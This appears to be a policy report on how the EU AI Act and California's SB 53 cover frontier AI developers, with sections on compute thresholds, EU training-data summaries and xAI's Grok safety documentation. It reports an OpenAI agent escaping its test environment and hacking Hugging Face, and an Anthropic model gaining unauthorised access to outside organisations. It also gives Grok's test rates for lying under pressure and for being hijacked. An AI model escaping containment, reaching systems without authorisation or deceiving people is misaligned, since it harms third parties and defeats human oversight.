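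The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so a developer cannot be sure of avoiding the extra duties by staying just below the threshold. But those duties would begin only after the Commission notifies the provider of its decision, and by then an open-weight model could already be on thousands of computers.

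An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The legislature removed that power, along with the bill's coverage of models below the compute threshold, according to the Assembly committee's *SB53 APCP analysis* (2025). Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

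### Frontier models below California's threshold

A fixed compute threshold covers fewer leading models as developers learn to get more from the same amount of compute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that public estimates of their compute had usually been too high. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, because Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models.

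Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, but it owes transparency reports only for models that are themselves above that threshold. If Anthropic released a Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 would not require a report on it, however capable it was. The EU threshold is low enough to cover such a model.

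DeepSeek's more recent work shows the same trend at a smaller scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 8 or 16 billion active parameters that came close to V4-Pro, or beat it, on several reasoning and coding benchmarks. Even at 16 billion, DeepSeek would have to train it on about 104 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek ran the benchmarks itself, on the models before their final training, so the results are modest evidence about the finished products. If the results hold up, a developer can match a model just below the European threshold with one far below it.

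Training compute still has practical advantages as a legal test. A developer can estimate compute before training a model but can measure the model's capabilities only afterwards, and the developer's choice of tests can influence the result. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but considers it the most suitable one for now.

Training compute is harder to check for closed models, whose size and training data are usually secret. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the California Department of Technology, when it considers new definitions in its review, to take into account whether outsiders could verify who is covered. Outsiders can calculate that DeepSeek-V4-Pro is within a few percent of a threshold because DeepSeek published the model's size and the number of training tokens. They can't do this for developers that publish neither number, and those developers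 tend to publish little safety documentation too.

### The EU's open-source exemption

For a model below 10^25, most of the EU's documentation duties depend on the licence. Publishing the weights is not enough to earn the exemption. The European Commission sets out these conditions:

1. **Licence.** Anyone must be free to obtain the model, use it, change it and pass it on. A ban on commercial use disqualifies the licence, as does a rule that companies with many users need separate permission. The developer may require credit and may add narrow, proportionate safety restrictions.
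2. **Payment.** The developer may not charge for these freedoms, even indirectly. It cannot make users buy support, offer the model only on its own paid or advertising-funded website, or demand personal data for purposes other than security. It may sell optional services alongside the free model.
3. **Information.** The developer must publish the weights, a description of the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations.
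4. **Systemic risk.** The model must not be a systemic-risk model.

A developer that meets all four conditions does not have to write technical documentation for the AI Office or integration documents for downstream companies. If it is based outside the EU, it does not need a representative there either. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary, because releasing the weights may reveal little about the data or how the developer obtained it.

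A developer that meets the other three conditions can still lose the exemption by failing the fourth. If DeepSeek's licence and business model qualify and V4-Pro used 9.7 × 10^24 operations, DeepSeek would have to provide a copyright policy and a training summary, but would have no duty under the Act's model rules to test for dangerous capabilities. With 4% more compute, or 1.01 × 10^25 operations, it would have to notify the Commission, appoint a representative, write both sets of documentation and take on all the extra duties for systemic-risk models, unless it persuaded the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk.

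Meta's Llama licences have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. The Commission rules out user thresholds of this kind, so Meta does not get the exemption just because people can download Llama. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive standard licence without such limits.

The Act's reason for the exemption is that an open model is already highly transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The Transparency Index scores of Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba only partly support this, since all three disclosed far more about their models' size and architecture than about risk.

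### Models from outside the EU

The EU Act covers developers of any nationality that place a model on the EU market, meaning that they first make it available there in the course of a commercial activity, free or for payment. According to the European Commission, a developer can do this through an API (an interface that lets other software call the model), a cloud service, a chatbot website, a mobile app or an upload to a public download site. The provider of an uploaded model is the uploader, not the company that runs the site. A Chinese developer that publishes weights for download in Europe as part of its business therefore has the provider's duties under the Act.

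Providers outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there, unless the open-source exemption applies. The representative gives the AI Office a contact in the EU for questions about the provider's documents. The requirement applies to xAI and Meta as well as DeepSeek, but not to Mistral, which is French.

Some models reach Europe indirectly. A developer might supply a model to a company in Singapore, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France. In the Commission's view, the model enters the EU market with the app, and its original developer is the provider. The developer can avoid this only by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products. If it does, the company selling the app becomes the provider and takes on the duties.

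The rule ensures that someone is responsible for each model that enters Europe, but the new provider may know little about how the model was made. A company that only downloaded the weights cannot easily summarise training data it has never seen, so it may have to persuade the original developer to help or choose another model.

Excluding only part of the EU market is unlikely to keep a developer outside the law. Meta's terms for Llama 4 withheld rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU, but this restriction did not apply to end users of products containing those models. European consumers could therefore still receive Llama 4 inside someone else's product, so it is hard to argue that Meta clearly and completely excluded the EU market. Excluding Europeans also seems to conflict with the open-source exemption, which requires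 that anyone be free to obtain the model.

European companies that adapt a foreign model rarely become its provider. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, they become one only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. Even then, the company's documentation and training summary only have to cover its own changes.

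When a developer updates its own model, the Commission treats everything built on the same pre-training run as one model. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, so the compute for both counts toward one total. The extra time for older models also covers later versions built on the same run, so a developer could release an improved version in 2026 and keep the August 2027 deadline. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came from a new run, so the duties applied as soon as it went on the EU market.

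The guidelines do not bind courts or providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that interprets the Act differently has to expect a dispute.

### California's revenue test

For developers above 10^26 operations, how much SB 53 requires depends on revenue. The $500 million threshold applies to gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including that of the developer's affiliates. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. The statute does not limit the total to revenue from AI, from California or from the United States.

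This wording favours independent laboratories over those that belong to large groups. Meta meets the revenue threshold through advertising and Alibaba through online shopping, even if their models earn nothing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, so the fund's revenue would be added to DeepSeek's. Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral have no corporate parent of that kind and would mostly be judged on their own sales.

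Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford to test its models and write reports, but it can badly understate how widely people use an open-weight model. A developer can have hundreds of millions of downloads and little income, because most users run the model on their own machines or buy access from another company.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is not a frontier model under SB 53 because it was trained with less than a tenth of the required compute. DeepSeek would therefore owe no report on it, regardless of the company's revenue.

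### Whether SB 53 reaches a foreign open-weight developer

SB 53 does not specify whether it applies to developers abroad, so it is unclear whether it would cover a Chinese developer that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, met the revenue test and posted the weights on a public site.

The law's text gives good reason to think that it covers foreign developers who offer their models for public download. It applies to any "person" who trains a frontier model, and AGORA's copy does not require that person to have an office in California or train the model there. To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, which closely matches a public download. The legislature also instructed courts to construe the law liberally. The law's purpose supports the same reading, since a foreign model that helped someone build a biological weapon would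 be as dangerous to Californians as a domestic one.

However, California's courts generally presume that a state law does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly says so. The developer would have written its code, trained the model and uploaded the weights in China. A court would also need jurisdiction over the company, and uploading weights that anyone in the world can download may not connect it closely enough to California. The developer might add that a state should not regulate foreign companies in a field so close to national security. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

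The case for coverage is much stronger if the developer also sells API access to Californian companies or offers its chatbot to Californian consumers. It would then be doing business in the state, and California could argue that it was regulating those sales rather than training in China. The outcome is much harder to predict for a developer that only posts weights and has no customers, staff or property in the United States.

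Even if the Attorney General won in court, the judgment might have little effect. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and a court in China may refuse to enforce it. SB 53 does not let the Attorney General take a model off the market. It also does not shift the developer's duties to the websites and cloud companies that distribute the model, whereas the EU rules sometimes shift duties to companies that build a model into their products. A foreign developer with American customers or investors has reasons to comply, but one without them could ignore the law with few consequences.

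The EU has more leverage over such a developer because it can fine the company a share of its worldwide turnover and order it to withdraw the model from the market. But the EU would also have trouble collecting a fine in China, and a withdrawal cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded. Both laws work best against companies that want to keep selling in the places that passed them.

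### New York and Illinois from 2027

Two more states will add duties in January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups their laws with California's as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's RAISE Act applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and takes effect on 1 January, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They will have to register with the state, publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.

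Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. California's legislature had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53.

Both laws focus on large frontier developers, so they will mostly add duties for companies already in California's upper tier. They do not appear to cover DeepSeek or Moonshot, given those companies' published levels of compute. For Meta and xAI, the Illinois audits could matter more than another published framework, because an auditor can check whether a company did what its documents describe.

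## EU training summaries before and after enforcement began

Many of the duties in the two laws depend on a model's training compute, its licence or its developer's revenue. But any company that has put a new general-purpose model on the EU market since 2 August 2025 has had to publish a training summary, even if the model is small, open-source and free.

This makes the summary the best available test of how much the law changed what developers publish. Outsiders can check whether a summary exists, and a research group in Dublin has been counting published summaries since January 2026, before the Commission could issue fines. The test is narrow because the summary covers training data, not safety.

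### What providers must disclose

The European Commission released the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. The *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". The template is a six-page Word file with three sections.

| Section | What the provider fills in |
|---|---|
| General information | The provider and its EU representative; the model and any model it builds on; the date it entered the EU market; the kinds of data used, with a size band for each; the latest collection date; the languages |
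| Data sources | Public datasets, with the large ones named; licensed and other private datasets; material crawled from the web; user data; synthetic data made by AI; any other source |
| Data processing | How the provider respected copyright holders' opt-outs, and how it removed illegal content |

For text, the provider ticks one of three size bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion.

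The most demanding part concerns web crawling. According to the European Commission, providers must name their crawlers, give the collection period, describe the content and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. MLex reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the scope of the 10% rule caused confusion.

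The Commission wanted the summary to help people exercise their rights. A publisher could use it to judge whether a developer respected an opt-out, and a privacy group could see whether the developer trained on its own users' data. The template requires more detail about some sources than others because the Commission also wanted to protect trade secrets.

Providers must publish the summary by the day the model enters the EU market. It must be easy to find on the provider's official website and accompany the model wherever the provider distributes it. Several models can share one summary if its contents would be identical for each. A provider that trains a model further must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes the contents significantly.

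### How the Dublin researchers grade a summary

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Dick Blankvoort, Harshvardhan Pandit and Maximilian Gahntz, 2026) splits the template into 242 questions. An evaluator gives each answer 1 point if it is sufficient, half a point if it is partly sufficient and none if it is missing or inadequate. A second person checks the scores. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla, which supported the research.

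The answers count toward two grades. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness covers whether readers can find the document, open it and understand it well enough to act on it. The researchers average the scores within each part of the form and then across the parts.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Methodology* (2026) weights its questions from 1 to 25. The provider's name has a weight of 5 and the date the model entered the EU market has a weight of 1, although readers need that date to tell whether the summary was late.

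| Grade | Minimum score | Researchers' label |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 95% | Excellent |
| A | 90% | Highly satisfactory |
| B+ | 80% | Satisfactory |
| B | 75% | Acceptable |
| C+ | 60% | Adequate |
| C | 50% | Marginal |
| D+ | 40% | Inadequate |
| D | 25% | Unsatisfactory |
| F | 0% | Unacceptable |

The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. It followed the template closely, with every field either completed or marked as not applicable. A document that Microsoft posted with its Phi-4 model received a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. In the part on data from the web, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". It left out the section on user data.

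The grades measure how well a provider completed the form. The researchers generally assume the answers are true unless the document contradicts itself, and they chose the weights by judgement. They also treat optional fields as mandatory, so a provider can lose points without breaking the law.

Small projects have an advantage because the score excludes questions that do not apply. Apertus used only public datasets and its developers ran no crawler, so they had few difficult questions to answer. A company that crawls the web, licenses archives and trains on its users' conversations has much more to describe, and more reason to withhold it.

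### From four summaries to 80

The researchers first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, using search engines, model pages, legal pages and technical reports, and found none. By 20 January 2026 they had found four from other developers: the model-hosting company Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-model developer Bria AI. They also graded Microsoft's document, though it was not labelled as a summary under the Act. The ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* described all four summaries as covering small or open-source models.

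In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised OpenAI, Google and Mistral for releasing GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 without training summaries, although all three companies had signed the Code of Practice. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro had only a short description of the kinds of data used to train the model.

Kieran Maynard's dataset of the summaries had 11 entries in July, and Maynard found six more documents on 23 July (*What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*). Two weeks later, the AI Accountability Lab published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab's current list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80 entries by early December.

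| Date in 2026 | Counted by | Summaries found | Providers newly found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | AI Accountability Lab | 4 | Hugging Face, Swiss AI Initiative, SpeakLeash, Bria AI |
| 23 July | Maynard | 17 | Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Thinking Machines, among others |
| 7 August | AI Accountability Lab | 39 | Anthropic, Mistral and MiniMax, among others |
| Early December | AI Accountability Lab | 80 | DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent, among others |

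Maynard searched separately from the lab, so the July figure is not strictly comparable with the others. Counting summaries also makes the practice look more widespread than it is, because Microsoft published 20 of the 80, many of them for older small models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2. The 80 summaries come from 28 providers, which is still seven times as many as in January.

In August, the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. By December it had found eight Chinese summaries: four from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, two from MiniMax, and one each from Tencent and DeepSeek.

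### The AI Office's requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, wrote that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model and how much access they give outside evaluators. The Commission also asked what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release.

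Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Some of the more than 30 companies may therefore have already published a summary.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. In October, Euronews identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the security questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews linked the requests to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.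 Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covers such incidents.

This evidence does not identify the companies that received the copyright questions. The stated targets were companies without a published summary, but that does not establish that DeepSeek, ByteDance or Tencent received them.

Companies must answer a formal request. According to Euractiv, if a company does not, the Commission can send another request and then fine the company for not replying. In early December, the AI Accountability Lab still described the AI Office's investigation of the summaries as ongoing, and no fine over a summary had become public.

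### Whether enforcement caused the filings

The duty to publish a summary existed for a year before the Commission could enforce it. The duty alone was apparently not enough for the six large developers that the Dublin researchers checked. By January, none of them had published summaries for the models they released that autumn and winter.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) gives 11 December 2025 as the date the model entered the EU market. The summary is marked as version 1 and dated 30 July 2026, which made it more than seven months late. OpenAI completed it three days before the Commission gained the power to fine developers for late summaries.

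In March, before any of the large developers' summaries had come to light, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) suggested that the companies were taking advantage of the time between the duty taking effect and its enforcement. The timing of OpenAI's document fits that explanation.

A more charitable explanation is that the companies needed more time. The template came out only nine days before the duty began, and in January Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required. A large company might need months to trace where its data came from and have lawyers check every sentence. This can explain a delay, but it is less convincing for one of nearly a year, since Hugging Face and a Polish volunteer project published much sooner. It also does not explain why OpenAI finished in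 the last week of July.

Maynard had already found summaries from Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI by 23 July, so fines and formal requests cannot have prompted them. Enforcement could have prompted these filings only if the companies knew it was coming. The four summaries from January show that some providers did not need that pressure to publish.

The Chinese filings are harder to date. The AI Accountability Lab lists summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent without publication dates. All three companies had already released at least one of the models concerned when the lab found only MiniMax's summary in August:

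- DeepSeek launched V4 on 24 April, according to Tech Jack Solutions.
- ByteDance began selling access to its video generator Seedance 2.0 outside China on 14 April, as CnTechPost reported in *ByteDance opens Seedance 2.0 API globally as OpenAI retreats* (2026).
- Tencent (2026) officially launched its language model Hy3 on 6 July.

When the summaries were due depended on when the models entered the EU market, which may differ from these launch dates. ByteDance offered Seedance 2.0 to businesses in more than 100 countries, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries*, but that figure alone does not show when European customers got access.

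The companies may have published their summaries after 7 August, or the AI Accountability Lab may have overlooked them. The lab could easily have missed them, since it reported finding some summaries by accident, on separate pages run by Google, Anthropic and Mistral. OpenAI lists its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. A central register would have settled the question, but Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* notes that none exists.

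Late publication is still the more likely explanation for DeepSeek and Tencent. The lab was paying attention to Chinese developers in August and named both companies when it complained about missing summaries. If the companies had already published their summaries, the lab overlooked two documents it had good reason to look for. It did not name ByteDance, so late discovery is more plausible for that company.

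Even if all three companies published after 7 August, they could have been responding to the Commission's new powers, to a formal request or to advice from their own lawyers. ByteDance also had reason to be careful because videos made with Seedance had led to copyright disputes with Disney, Netflix and other studios, and it had delayed the international launch over them.

The evidence that enforcement had an effect is therefore strong for OpenAI and weaker for the Chinese companies. The approaching deadline plausibly also prompted Google and Anthropic to publish, since both did so only after months without any summaries, but the available counts do not show precisely enough when their documents appeared to be sure.

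### Good system cards and late summaries

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily published detailed system cards but missed the deadline for the training summaries that EU law required. A developer's record on safety documentation is therefore a poor guide to its openness about data.

A system card can reassure customers and regulators, but a precise list of training sources can help a copyright holder sue the company. The AI Accountability Lab gave the example of Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments to train Claude. Anthropic's summaries did not name the websites it had scraped, so readers could not use them to check the allegation.

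By December, the lab had found summaries for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, but none for six earlier ones, from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI went back and documented GPT-5.2, but the lab could find no summaries for its video generator Sora 2 or its open-weight GPT-OSS models.

IBM is the most surprising absence. It came first in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but the lab had found no EU summary from it and listed four of its Granite models as missing one. IBM may have disclosed much of the same information elsewhere, but the Act requires it on the official template.

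### Why the missing list is not a list of violations

In December the AI Accountability Lab listed 46 models that, in its preliminary view, needed a summary but did not seem to have one. Google had 14 of them, more than any other provider. A model can be on this list for several reasons, only some of which involve a breach of the law.

The lab may have missed some summaries, and it asks readers to send in any it did not find. A provider that hides its summary on an obscure page may still be breaking the rule that summaries must be easy to find, but that is a lesser fault than not writing one.

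One summary may also cover several models, but not if their training data differs, which outsiders usually cannot check. In August the lab had found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. It acknowledged that Sol might not need its own if OpenAI had built it on Luna, but decided to count such models separately in future. Google publishes summaries for whole model families, which makes it hard to tell which models they cover.

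The list includes Writer's Palmyra X5, which the Foundation Model Transparency Index assessed as the company's flagship model of May 2025. If Writer was already offering it in Europe then, its summary is not due until August 2027. The lab says it leaves out models with the later deadline, so this entry may be a mistake, or the lab may have reason to think the model reached the EU later.

The Act also imposes no obligations on a provider for a model that it has not placed on the EU market. A model's absence from the list does not mean that its developer has complied. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai do not appear in any of the lab's three lists of graded, pending and missing summaries.

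### The grades

The table gives the AI Accountability Lab's grades as of early December for the developers this reference covers and for five others whose filings are useful for comparison. Thinking Machines is an American AI company, and Midjourney makes image and video generators.

| Developer | Models graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Inkling, Inkling Small | C+ | C+ |
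| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 4 | C+ | C |
| Tencent | Hy3 | C+ | C |
| MiniMax | M3 | C+ | C |
| xAI | Grok Voice Think Fast | C+ | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Mistral | Large 3, Small 4, three Ministral 3 models | C | C |
| OpenAI | Six models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Seven other summaries, including Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
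| Meta | Muse Spark, Muse Image, Muse Glimmer | C | D+ |
| ByteDance | Seed 2.0 Pro, Seedance 2.0, Seedance 2.5 | C | D+ |
| ByteDance | Seedream 5.0 Pro | C | D |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Midjourney | Image and video models | D | D+ |
| Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai | None listed | – | – |

The order is very different from the AI Safety Index, which Anthropic and OpenAI lead by a wide margin. Here xAI and Mistral match or beat Anthropic's usual grades. But the gaps are small. Of the 64 summaries the lab had graded, 46 received a C or C+ for transparency, so most large developers disclose about equally little.

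Only Midjourney and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored below DeepSeek for transparency. Midjourney, which had tied with xAI for last place in the Transparency Index, has since published a summary covering its whole family of image and video models. Even a poor summary is a change for Midjourney and Mistral, which had both disclosed very little.

Fifteen summaries received a B or better for transparency. Most came from European or open-source projects, including Pleias and OpenLLM France, but one was NVIDIA's summary for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that well-funded laboratories should be able to do what small teams have managed. These laboratories can afford the work, but the small teams often had simpler data and less fear of lawsuits, and more funding doesn't remove those differences.

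### What a reader can learn from a summary

The size bands give very little information. Maynard compared 11 models and found six in the top band for text and five in the middle one. The top band included Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, as well as Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which has only three billion parameters. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model in it could have been trained on 10,000 times as much text as another. Bria AI was the only provider to give specific figures, of up to 19.2 billion tokens and 479 million images.

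Outsiders cannot use the summaries to work out whether a model crosses the threshold for systemic risk, because the top band gives only a minimum number of tokens and the template has no field for active parameters. DeepSeek's technical report for V4, which no law required it to publish, is far more useful for this purpose.

The answers about types of source are more informative. Maynard reports that Meta, OpenAI and xAI said they had used all six types: public datasets, licensed data, other private data, their own crawlers, user data and synthetic data. Bria AI used only licensed images. Google answered only three of the six questions, and the blanks don't establish that it did not use those sources.

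OpenAI's seven-page summary for GPT-5.2 is typical of filings from large laboratories. OpenAI states that it used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours of audio. It names its crawler, GPTBot, and gives a collection period of about 2018 to August 2025. It also trained on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' privacy settings, and on synthetic data from earlier models such as GPT-5.

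A publisher learns much less from OpenAI's summary. OpenAI names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and does not give the version. Common Crawl's contents change with each collection, so a publisher cannot tell which of its pages were in the copy OpenAI used. OpenAI identifies none of its private datasets. Where the form asks for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists types of site, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories".

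The AI Accountability Lab found in August that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for domains. It also objected to vague wording, such as a statement that a company "may" filter out illegal content, which leaves readers unsure whether it did. Uncertainty about the scope of the 10% rule might excuse an incomplete list, but it doesn't seem to excuse omitting the list entirely.

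The Commission's template is partly to blame. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of datasets, and criticised the Commission for settling on broad ranges. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares such rules to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures are effective. The Commission says exact figures could expose trade secrets. This is a fair argument about dataset size, but it does not apply to the missing domain names, which the template requires.

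The template has no field for dangerous capabilities, risk tests or the safeguards on a finished model. Its closest question is about removing illegal content from the training data, but much of what could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network is legal to publish. OpenAI says it filtered GPT-5.2's training data for "quality and safety" but doesn't explain what it removed. A provider could fill in every field perfectly and receive an A+ without ever having tested whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon.

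## xAI and the documentation of Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety document and published one six weeks later. California had not yet passed SB 53, so the law did not require that first document. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice did influence xAI's later documents, but its newest framework is vaguer about acceptable risk than the version it published voluntarily.

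### Grok 4's release and the August documents

On 10 February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft risk management framework. It applied only to future models "not currently in development", and xAI promised an updated version within three months. The company missed that deadline, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, citing findings by the watchdog group The Midas Project.

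xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July. The day before, the Grok chatbot had produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said that it had been "too eager to please" and that xAI would fix the problem. According to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025), he and his team did not mention the episode during their hour-long demonstration of the new model.

Researchers at other laboratories criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a system card. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who called the release "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as companies that usually publish such documents, but those from Meta and DeepSeek for their main models that year had no risk-test results. Marks and Barak worked for xAI's competitors, but anyone could check that the card was missing. Fortune reported that xAI claimed to have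 tested Grok 4 internally but gave no details.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August, 42 days after the launch. It reports risk tests and safeguards, so it is a system card despite its title. The results are for the versions available to customers in August, with the safeguards xAI had added by then. They do not show which tests xAI had run before the launch.

On the same day, xAI (2025) published the overdue framework, which set two numerical limits for releasing a model:

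- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted biological or chemical knowledge.
- It must lie on fewer than half of the questions in MASK, a test of honesty under pressure.

MASK compares the model's answer when it has a reason to lie with the belief it states in a neutral setting. The framework also listed steps in making a biological or chemical weapon that Grok should not help with. xAI had identified these steps with outside experts, including the research organisations SecureBio and RAND.

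| Date | What xAI did | Position of the laws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | Published the draft framework | No duties under either law |
| 9 July 2025 | Released Grok 4 without a safety document | 24 days before the EU duties began |
| 20 August 2025 | Published the Grok 4 card and revised framework | 18 days after the EU duties began; 40 days before the governor signed SB 53 |
| 17 November 2025 | Published the Grok 4.1 card | SB 53 signed but not in effect |
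| 30 December 2025 | Revised the framework for SB 53 | Two days before SB 53 took effect |
| 7 April 2026 | Published the Grok 4.20 card | SB 53 in effect |
| 30 June 2026 | Replaced the framework | 33 days before EU enforcement began |
| 14 July 2026 | Published the Grok 4.5 card | 19 days before EU enforcement began |
| 12 August 2026 | Published the Grok 4.6 card | Both laws enforceable |

Of the two laws, only the EU Act could have required any of the work behind the August 2025 documents, because SB 53 was still a bill, which xAI could at most have anticipated. The Act may explain why xAI tested Grok 4 and wrote up the results. The timing fits, and xAI noted in the card that the tested versions were available in the EU. But if xAI was already offering Grok 4 there in July, it had until August 2027 to meet the Act's duties for that model. The July criticism and xAI's own overdue promise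 better explain why it published the results, since under the Act they go to the AI Office, not the public.

### What changed for SB 53

On 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) renamed its policy the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and stated that it complied with SB 53. Most of the text, including both numerical limits, came from the August version. Several changes closely follow the statute. xAI had previously focused on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but now adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It also named the technical standards it consults, described how it protects model weights, and made specific staff responsible for audits and for watching for critical incidents.

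SB 53 also appears to have changed xAI's model cards. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes six of the seven items in the statute's basic transparency report: the model's languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with xAI's website and a contact address. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published five months earlier, had none of these six. The Grok 4.20 card omits the seventh item, the model's release date. It gives only the card's own date, and xAI wrote in it that the model was already publicly available.

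These six items are the clearest sign of California's influence on xAI's cards, but none of them concerns risk. xAI had been publishing risk-test results since August 2025.

### Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 compared

The table compares the card for Grok 4 with the one for Grok 4.20, which xAI published after SB 53 took effect. The Grok 4.20 results are for the single-agent version.

| Item | Grok 4, August 2025 | Grok 4.20, April 2026 |
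|---|---|---|
| Risks tested | Criminal requests, hijacking, deception, sycophancy, political bias, biology, chemistry, hacking, persuasion | The same except political bias, plus overconfidence, sabotage and support for users' delusions |
| Methods | Internal set of harmful requests; public benchmarks | The same, plus an automated audit of behaviour |
| Harmful chat requests answered | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful agent tasks (AgentHarm violation rate) | 14% | 30% |
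| Successful hijacking attempts (AgentDojo) | 2% | 33% |
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 27% |
| Hacking challenges solved (CyBench) | 43% | 53% |
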